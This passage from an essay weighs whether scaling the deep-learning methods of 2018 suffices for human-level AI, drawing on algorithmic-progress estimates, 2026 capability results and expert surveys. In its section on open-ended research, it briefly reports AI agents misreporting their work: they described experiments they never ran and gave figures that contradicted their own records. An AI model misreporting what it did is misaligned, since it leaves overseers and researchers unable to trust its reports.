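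Bigger models still do not explain all of the gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models helped about as much as using ten times more computing power in the first stage of training, though the models then cost more to run. If that is right, the gain came from applying an old rule to a known kind of network. Whether that is a breakthrough depends on whether a new idea dates from when someone first writes it down or from when someone first makes it work.

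### Measuring the value of an idea

Some researchers have tried to measure how much new ideas contributed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed hundreds of models and attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to scaling and the rest to better algorithms. It estimated that the transformer cut the computing power needed to reach the same result by a factor of about 7, with a range from 3 to 46, which was around a fifth of all algorithmic progress over nine years.

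Gundlach and colleagues came to a different conclusion about the transformer by training LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was about 8-fold in their smallest comparison and 29-fold in a larger one, and they extrapolated it to 352-fold at the computing budgets typical of 2023. In their reconstruction, the algorithms of 2023 were 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM, and the transformer's share of that, measured in logarithms because gains multiply, was

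log 352 / log 3,360 ≈ 72 percent

A better balance between model size and data, which DeepMind worked out in 2022, contributed a factor of 3.7, and all the smaller improvements together contributed a factor of 2.6. The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so the result depends on a long extrapolation and is sensitive to small errors in the measured trends.

If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, most of the algorithmic progress came from one new idea, the transformer, and most of its value appeared only at large scale. A researcher who tested a transformer on a small computer in 2017 would have seen a useful improvement but no sign of how important it would become. They point out that other ideas may look equally modest until someone spends enough money on them.

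Converting the same figures into years of growth in computing power gives a rough idea of how much the later ideas mattered. Computing power for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so an *f*-fold gain equals log *f* / log 4.1 years of that growth. By that measure, the transformer was worth about four years and the improvements after it (3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 9.6) about 1.6 years. Ho and colleagues' estimate of total progress is 6.5 times Gundlach and colleagues'. If later ideas account for the whole difference, they were worth about three years in total.

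Better data may explain part of that difference. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold, and newer models improved it 3.7-fold. Improving data by filtering web pages takes skill, but hardly anyone in 2018 would have called it a conceptual breakthrough.

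A developer with unlimited money and only the ideas of 2018 might therefore have matched the text predictors of 2023 one and a half to three years after they appeared. The estimate leaves out feedback and reasoning. It also assumes that old methods eventually achieve the same results as newer ones if given enough computing power, which people who think ideas are missing deny.

### The stall that did not come

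Progress from known methods clearly didn't stall between 2018 and 2023. The years after GPT-4 are a better test, because many people then thought that pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, had reached its limit.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published measurements relevant to this question in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), showing how well the company's models predict a sample of OpenAI's code that they had not seen in training. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability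 of the right token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to 47 percent.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity over time. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster rate.

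At the end of 2025, someone with these numbers could have fairly argued that pretraining was close to stalling. OpenAI's models kept improving in the meantime, largely through reinforcement learning, and then pretraining sped up too. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the figures to confirm that there was no plateau.

The acceleration might not have needed a new idea. The pseudonymous commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of ordinary research all at once and caught up on computing power. gw infers this from public remarks, and the loss figures can't confirm it. If gw is right, progress was slow in those years because OpenAI had trouble carrying out a known method, not because of the method's limits. The sample is also all code from one company,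 so improvement on other kinds of text may have been less dramatic. Even so, eight years after the interviews, the prediction that progress would stall early has failed.

### Six gaps from the interviews

The claim that particular abilities needed particular ideas has a more mixed record. The table lists six abilities that interviewees thought machines lacked in 2018. The last column is a judgement, since the companies publish too little about their recent models for anyone to be sure.

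| Gap named in 2018 | By 2023 | In 2026 | What narrowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting language to the world | Answered questions on most subjects and could interpret images | Agents carry out long written instructions, but sometimes drift from them | Larger text predictors, with images added later |
| Common sense | Near the top of tests that had defeated the systems of 2018, with some odd mistakes | Good on everyday questions, weaker on practical matters such as using the time available | Mostly scaling |
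| Cause and effect | Explained familiar causes, unreliable on unfamiliar ones | Agents improve a method by running experiments, but choose poor tests of open questions | Scaling, then training on tasks with feedback |
| Learning from few examples | Picked up a text task from a few examples in the prompt | The same for harder tasks, but training still takes enormous amounts of data | Scaling, for learning within a prompt |
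| Planning | Short plans; early agents soon went astray | Can build and publish a phone app, but fail at week-long research | Reinforcement learning, larger models and software tools |
| Reasoning | School mathematics, with frequent errors | Proofs of famous open problems | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and proof-checking software |

Scaling gave trained networks a human-like ability to learn from few examples without making their training resemble human learning. GPT-3 could do a new task after seeing it done a few times, which is what a user cares about. But an American child hears around 6 million words a year, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), and at that rate would take nearly 40,000 years to hear the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 trained on. A critic who complained in 2018 that deep learning needed too much data could make the same complaint in 2026.

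Planning improved later and less evenly. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), researchers asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. But OpenAI's own figures, which Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (November 2026), show that agents completed only 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running models.

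AI improved most at reasoning. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, which independent mathematicians ran through several proof checkers the next day. OpenAI had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May and the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and released 706 significant results at once in October.

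In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem needing an insight whose timing nobody could predict. They were right about that almost until the problem was solved. Williams reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Tao had also said in March that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

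In Alpöge's own account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the search began in a simpler setting and Alpöge steered it towards one where combining two ideas looked promising. Claude made a key suggestion near the end. The proof therefore shows that a descendant of the text predictors of 2018 can take part in reasoning at the highest level, but not that an AI can find such ideas by itself. The network itself doesn't seem to have needed the kind of hybrid Marcus wanted. Marcus could fairly reply that Lean is symbolic software, and that its strict checking is a large part of why the combination works.

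### Bengio's doubt about text

Bengio had told Ford that a computer would struggle to get the meaning of words from reading "lots and lots of text" unless it could link them to real things. This was a reasonable view, because a person who knows no Hungarian can look up word after word in a Hungarian dictionary without finding out what any of them refers to. A network that sees only words might likewise learn which words go together without learning anything about the world.

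The opposing argument starts from the point that information about the world helps a network predict text. Consider the sentence "Anna left the butter in the sun, and when she came back it had ...". A network that gives "melted" a probability of 1 percent has a loss of −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6, and one that gives it 50 percent has a loss of about 0.7. Information about which words are common in English reduces the loss a little, but information about what the sun does to butter reduces it much more, and training favours any change to the weights that captures it. People who could see and touch things wrote the text, so its patterns contain a lot of information about those things.

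A small experiment in 2022 gave evidence for this. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers. When they altered those numbers to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal in that position. The network had learned something like a board from the moves alone. The world is harder to reconstruct, though, than an Othello board, which has only 64 squares.

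GPT-3, which trained only on text, was the first large test. Brown and colleagues told it that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down very fast, and it used the invented word sensibly in a new sentence. This was close to Marcus's "schmister" example, which he had thought deep learning had no mechanism to handle. By the time of ChatGPT, text predictors could explain jokes, follow instructions and answer questions about everyday objects they had never seen. They also made mistakes that no child would make, but larger models did better at all of this, and nobody had to link the words to objects first.

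Bengio had only called it hard to gain a useful grasp of language from reading alone. If he meant that it was impossible, he was wrong. According to Plus' *The agent perspective* (2020), he still thought in August 2020 that true AI would have to interact with the world, but he also explained how machines could already extract meaning from language by representing words mathematically.

Later work also partly followed the approach Bengio had favored. GPT-4 and its successors accept images, so what AI systems can do in 2026 no longer shows what can be learned from text alone. Agents now learn by acting, for example by running a program, reading the error message and trying again. This resembles the learning in virtual worlds that Bengio hoped would teach networks about cause and effect. But he had expected networks to learn language through this kind of experience, whereas they learned language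 first, which made the agents possible.

A stricter version of the doubt still holds. A model trained only on text can explain a lot about bicycles but can't ride one, and robotics was among the areas where AI did worst against the 2016 milestone forecasts. But this is a gap in physical skill, and Bengio's doubt in 2018 was about understanding words.

Scaling produced most of the abilities in language, common sense and learning from examples that interviewees thought would need a specific new idea. Scaling alone didn't do the same for planning and reasoning, where reinforcement learning provided much of the remaining improvement.

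### Human-level AI as a whole

Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do every task better and more cheaply than people. No AI system can do this in December 2026, so the claim that human-level AI needs more than the methods of 2018 can't be refuted yet. The best evidence for that claim is what current systems still do badly.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 illustrate it. In Xuan's *REE* (2026), agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working solution to a scientific problem, and a program scored the result. The two best agents beat an established expert solution on 86 and 81 percent of 100 problems, mostly by adapting or combining known methods. In Welleck's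 *Into the Unknown* (2026), agents had to write follow-ups to scientific papers, meeting conditions that scientists had set. None of the 135 follow-ups met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examine the problem most closely in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, gave each to an agent with six days and $3,000 of model usage, and had the original authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of their papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half the budget unspent.

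One explanation is that the training rule for reasoning needs a value for *R*, and nobody can write a program that checks whether a research question was worth asking. If that is the whole problem, developers might solve it with known methods, by having people or other models grade open-ended work. But Kirgis and colleagues' agents did get such grades. AI reviewers rejected their drafts through dozens of revisions and spotted many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents added caveats and carried on. They lacked the judgement to start again even after this criticism, which looks more like the kind of gap people meant in 2018.

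This evidence is limited because Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written the results, and developers have since replaced the models with better ones. The three people who describe the chasm also co-wrote the study. The gaps in the table looked just as fundamental in 2018, and several closed without the expected idea. Pachocki argues that the various methods in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. If so, better predictors may also bring better judgement.

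The case that human-level AI needs more than the methods of 2018 is therefore weaker than it was, but it hasn't been refuted. It depends heavily on how big a change has to be to count as a new idea. AI has already needed new ideas to get this far if they include having models write out their reasoning and training them on checked answers. If a new idea has to be as different from earlier methods as the transformer was from the LSTM, AI hasn't needed one since 2017, and nobody knows whether it will.

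AI systems might also supply the missing ideas. Owen and Bye (2026) tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* by asking AI agents to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain. The test was an early version and covered only one technique. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

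## Later studies that asked whether deep learning is enough

Between 2019 and early 2020, just before GPT-3 appeared, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about the limits of deep learning. None of the surveys from 2016 to 2018 had covered the subject as directly. Two later surveys included a question specifically about scaling, one in 2022 for language technology and one in 2025 for AGI.

### Twenty-five interviews before GPT-3

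Cremer, who published the study in 2021, wanted the interviewees' reasons for their views, so they did not have to predict when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. The interviewees were eight machine learning researchers, seven computer scientists with other specialities in AI, three philosophers, and seven people from psychology, neuroscience, mathematics and engineering. Each talked for 30 to 60 minutes about what stood between deep learning and high-level machine intelligence, which Cremer defined as algorithms that together match average adults on tests of the mental abilities needed for economically relevant work. The definition did not require a machine to be cheap or to do physical work such as plumbing.

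The interviewees named 40 limitations. Some were narrow, such as adversarial attacks, in which a change too small for a person to notice makes a network misclassify an image. Others were very broad, such as conscious perception. One limitation, that networks were poor at building and parsing sentences by the rules of grammar, had stopped being a serious problem by the time of ChatGPT.

The total of 40 limitations doesn't measure how much deep learning was missing, because several overlap and a question such as "What do you believe deep learning will never be able to do?" would lead almost anyone to name one. Cremer chose people for the variety of their arguments and did not count how many held each view, so the study can't show which view was more common.

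The study's main result is a list of five issues on which the experts disagreed. Cremer included an issue if optimists and pessimists used it to support opposite conclusions.

| Matter | The question in dispute |
|---|---|
| Abstraction | Do current networks form abstract concepts effectively? |
| Generalisation | Is the way networks handle new examples a reason for optimism? |
| Explanatory models | Can deep learning build compact models of what causes what, and does it need to? |
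| Emergence of planning | Will networks learn long-term planning if their training environment is complex enough? |
| Intervention | Does deep learning have to learn by acting in the real world, and can it? |

Optimists were impressed by how well networks generalised to test examples they had not trained on. They pointed out that networks learned useful representations of the world without built-in human knowledge of the subject. Pessimists replied that a network needed a disproportionate amount of extra data for each new feature. One said that deep learning worked well for clearly defined tasks with plenty of labelled data, but that many tasks people care about are not like that. Both sides could be right about the facts, because test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples. A network trained on daytime photographs may do very well on other daytime photographs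 but badly on ones taken at night.

Optimists thought that scaling might produce new skills, including reasoning and planning, as well as improve existing ones. Pessimists rarely believed that more data and computing power alone would do this. Later progress partly supported both sides, since it came partly from larger networks and partly from reinforcement learning and software tools.

Two optimists were confident that the foundations were in place, but they still expected progress to take more than running the programs of 2019 on bigger machines. One thought existing techniques would certainly work with "evolutionary amounts of compute", roughly as much computation as evolution needed to produce the human brain. This person thought a more likely route was "business as usual" with much more computing power, but also "some ingenuity and good ideas". The other thought that incremental work,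 such as training networks on public collections of computer code, could lead all the way to superintelligence.

### Language researchers in 2022

In May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP). Their paper, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, reports the answers of 327 active researchers, about 5 percent of those eligible. Only 17 percent agreed, even weakly, that scaling up "established existing techniques" would be enough to solve, in practice, any important real-world problem in the field, using as much data and computing power as might come to exist this century.

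Respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree, by choosing one of five bands (0–20 percent, 20–40 percent and so on). The average guess was 47 percent, counting each band as its midpoint. A typical language researcher in 2022 doubted that scaling was enough and believed that nearly half the field disagreed. This error was the largest in the survey, and the use of bands doesn't explain it, because the average would have been 10 percent if everyone had chosen the right band.

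Other answers help to show what the doubters thought was missing:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques will be enough for any important problem | 17% |
| Some important problems will need explicit linguistic structure | 50% |
| Some important problems will need strong assumptions designed by experts | 51% |
| Recent large-scale machine learning is a significant step towards AGI | 57% |
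| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% |
| A model also trained on images, actions or other data could do so | 67% |

The first and third rows allow a rough estimate of support for the three positions, at least for language. About 17 percent thought scaling was enough, and 51 percent wanted experts to build in assumptions. The questionnaire's examples of such assumptions included symbolic systems and building blocks inspired by human cognition. If the two groups did not overlap, about 32 percent thought that scaling would fall short but that no such assumptions were necessary, which is close to the view that neural networks need new ideas of some other kind. The 51 percent figure probably overstates support for hybrids, because building blocks inspired by human cognition could be parts of a neural network.

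The scaling statement was also easy to reject, because a researcher who thought that scaling would solve everything except the translation of a few rare languages would have had to disagree with it. And it was about language technology, so it doesn't show what the same people thought AGI required. More than half of them considered recent large models a significant step towards AGI.

This survey also found a regional difference in views on methods, which the surveys of 2016 to 2018 were not designed to detect. In the United States, 61 percent of respondents thought a model trained only on text could understand language, compared with 31 percent in Europe.

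### The AAAI survey of 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked the question about AGI in a survey for its presidential panel on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 percent worked in corporate research (AAAI 2025). About a fifth were students. The panel's 24 members included Etzioni, Russell and Brooks.

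In the best-known result, 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Probably not all 475 respondents answered this question, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning, and 31 percent chose embodied AI. Most of the percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety are exactly what 160 respondents would produce. If a similar number answered the AGI question, the margin of sampling error would be about 7 points either way, too small to overturn the majority. A bigger concern is that people with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to choose that topic.

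The section on reasoning gives a clearer idea of what respondents wanted instead. They estimated the minimum share of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8 percent put it at half or more. It is hard to say what half means in practice, because a language model that sends its proofs to a symbolic proof checker might be 99 percent neural by computing power and 50 percent symbolic by number of components. Still, the answers suggest that many respondents favoured hybrids over pure neural networks. AAAI members may be more favourable to symbolic methods than the machine learning authors whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, because AAAI covers all of AI, including fields that grew out of the symbolic tradition.

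News reports then described the question in different terms. According to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, the 76 percent were talking about scaling up large language models, although the question's phrase, "current AI approaches", is much broader. In *Beyond big models*, on IBM's website, Brodsky wrote that most of the researchers believed deep learning alone was not enough. But someone could believe that scaling would fail and still expect a better kind of deep learning to succeed, as Bengio did in 2018. Francesca Rossi, the IBM researcher who led the panel, favoured combining deep learning with symbolic methods. She told Brodsky that a symbolic component could check whether a language model's answer made logical sense, and IBM was working on such a project.

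Scaling was a minority view in both surveys, even though the first came after GPT-3 and the second after GPT-4. The share who rejected it was 83 percent in 2022 and 76 percent in 2025, but the difference is very weak evidence that opinion moved in its favour, because the two groups came from different fields and answered different questions.

A larger survey suggests that researchers can doubt scaling and still expect AGI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reported on 4,260 researchers surveyed in June and July 2024. Of these, 51 percent agreed that AGI was inevitable, 24 percent disagreed and the rest were neutral. The published results include no question about scaling. But if the same people had answered both surveys in the same proportions, at least 27 percent (51 + 76 − 100) would have thought both that AGI was inevitable and that scaling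 current approaches was unlikely to produce it.

### Earlier dates for human-level AI

Researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are another way to check whether opinion followed the evidence, though they are about timing rather than whether new ideas are needed. Later surveys sampled much the same population as the 2016 Expert Survey.

| Survey | What machines had to be able to do | Respondents | 50% chance by |
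|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 352 | 2061 |
| 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 296 | 2060 |
| 2022 | As in 2016 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | As in 2016 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The 2019 date is for an easier target, and AI Impacts warns that the rewording makes much of the 2019 data hard to compare with the other rounds. Zhang and colleagues also combined the individual forecasts differently. Their method gives 2058 for the 2016 answers. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059.

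The transformer, GPT-2 and GPT-3 all came out between 2016 and 2022, but the forecast moved by one year in that time. It then moved by thirteen years in the fourteen months when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. If researchers had been revising their forecasts steadily as technical results came out, more of the shift should have come earlier. Perhaps many of them changed their minds only when they could use such a system themselves, or when everyone around them was talking about one. The wider sample in 2023 doesn't explain the jump, because authors from the two original conferences answered much like the rest.

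The forecast for the full automation of labour moved differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the forecast date as 2136 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. Researchers therefore expected full automation later in 2022 than they had in 2016, although GPT-3 had appeared in between. The wording of questions also still mattered a great deal. In 2023, people who gave a number of years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave probabilities implied 34 years. That gap is wider than the shift in the HLMI forecast since 2022, but wording doesn't explain the shift, because both surveys used both forms of the question.

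An earlier date could mean more confidence in known methods, or more confidence that somebody would find the missing ideas now that far more people were looking for them, with far more money. The AAAI result fits the second explanation better, although it came from a different group. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, treat the limits of scaling and of current network designs as one of the main sources of disagreement about AGI. They note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

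### Who changed their mind

Several of Ford's interviewees have since returned to the question in public, and Hinton seems to have changed his views the most. In 2018 he thought it might take 10 to 100 years for a machine to hold a two-hour conversation as well as a person. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He had also begun to suspect that backpropagation was a better way of learning than whatever the brain uses, although in 2017 he had urged young researchers to distrust it and look for something new.

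Bengio changed his mind mostly about timing. In 2018 he refused to guess when human-level AI would arrive. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that it might arrive within a few years or decades, though researchers had thought it was decades or even centuries away. He still considered slow, deliberate reasoning the main gap. The first models trained specifically to reason appeared in 2024, so he was right about where the next large improvement would come from, though it required a less radical change than he had seemed to expect in 2018.

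Hassabis has kept roughly the same position, but his list of obstacles has become shorter. In 2018 he named four major remaining problems, and by early 2026 he said AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs. Fortune (2026) reported that AI leaders at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January clearly disagreed about how close current models were to human intelligence.

LeCun's views have changed very little. In early 2025 he told the news agency AFP that making large language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He objects to language models, not to neural networks in general. He has since left Meta to start a company that works on getting machines to learn about the world by observing it, the problem he put first in 2018.

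In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) said that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI despite about half a trillion dollars of investment. That is still true, but it doesn't show that further scaling would fail. Marcus and LeCun now often appear together as critics of scaling, but they disagree about the remedy much as Marcus and Bengio did in 2018, since LeCun still wants a neural network.

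Russell, another of Ford's interviewees, called the vast investments in scaling "misplaced" when he commented on the AAAI report to New Scientist (TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough* reprints his remarks). He thought it had become obvious about a year earlier that conventional scaling was running out of benefits. Slow improvement in text prediction in early 2025 gave this some support, but OpenAI's figures show improvement speeding up again in 2026, which counts against his claim. He also complained that nobody had made a comparable effort to understand how the systems worked, and that complaint doesn't depend on whether scaling keeps improving them.

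Hinton and Bengio, who changed their views the most, were already committed to neural networks in 2018, so it was easier for them to accept that a method they had helped invent was better than they had thought. Marcus and LeCun had each named something specific that was missing, and each can still find failures that fit his diagnosis. These are only a few famous researchers, and their views don't show how often ordinary researchers changed their minds.

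### What "current methods" means after eight years

Most of these questions and statements depend on a word such as "current" or "existing". In 2018 the current methods were mainly networks trained on labelled examples, along with reinforcement learning for games. By mid-2022 they included very large transformers trained to predict text. By early 2025 a respondent might also have included models trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning, or considered them too new to count, since the AAAI wording doesn't specify which methods qualify.

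A researcher who said in 2018, 2022 and 2025 that current methods were not enough would therefore have rejected three different sets of methods. Suppose human-level AI needed five ideas that nobody had in 2018, all about equally hard, and the field had found three of them by 2025. The researcher would have been right every time, and surveys would have recorded no change of opinion despite that progress. A stable majority against scaling therefore doesn't prove that researchers ignored the evidence or that the methods of 2018 were a dead end.

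"Scaling" has also become a broader term. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes the computing power a model uses while answering, as well as the power used to train it. It also discusses running more copies of the same model, which makes no single copy more intelligent but could staff a large organisation of digital workers. *Position* (2026) argues that scaling one large model has diminishing returns and recommends building systems of agents instead. A team of a hundred copies of one model would therefore count as scaling in the first paper but as an alternative to scaling in the second.

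Cremer had expected this problem. The interviewees disagreed about what deep learning was, and Cremer warned against using their answers to estimate progress more than a few years ahead. The study's definition required every step of the computation to be differentiable, so that backpropagation could reach every part of the system. The networks inside the leading systems of 2026 still fit that definition, but the systems as a whole do not. When an agent runs a program or sends a proof to Lean, no error signal can pass back through the program or the proof checker, so reinforcement learning has to rely on the final result alone. People who predicted in 2019 that deep learning would be enough could therefore claim to have been right by calling the rest of the system a set of tools, as could those who predicted a need for symbolic methods, by calling the whole system a hybrid.

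Researchers who still think human-level AI needs a new idea have less reason than in 2018 to expect a long wait after somebody finds it. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that most of this time was spent scaling up. The large computers now exist, so a laboratory that believed in a new method could use it to train a very large model almost at once. This doesn't mean anyone will find the idea sooner, and small experiments might not reveal its value, just as they didn't reveal the transformer's.
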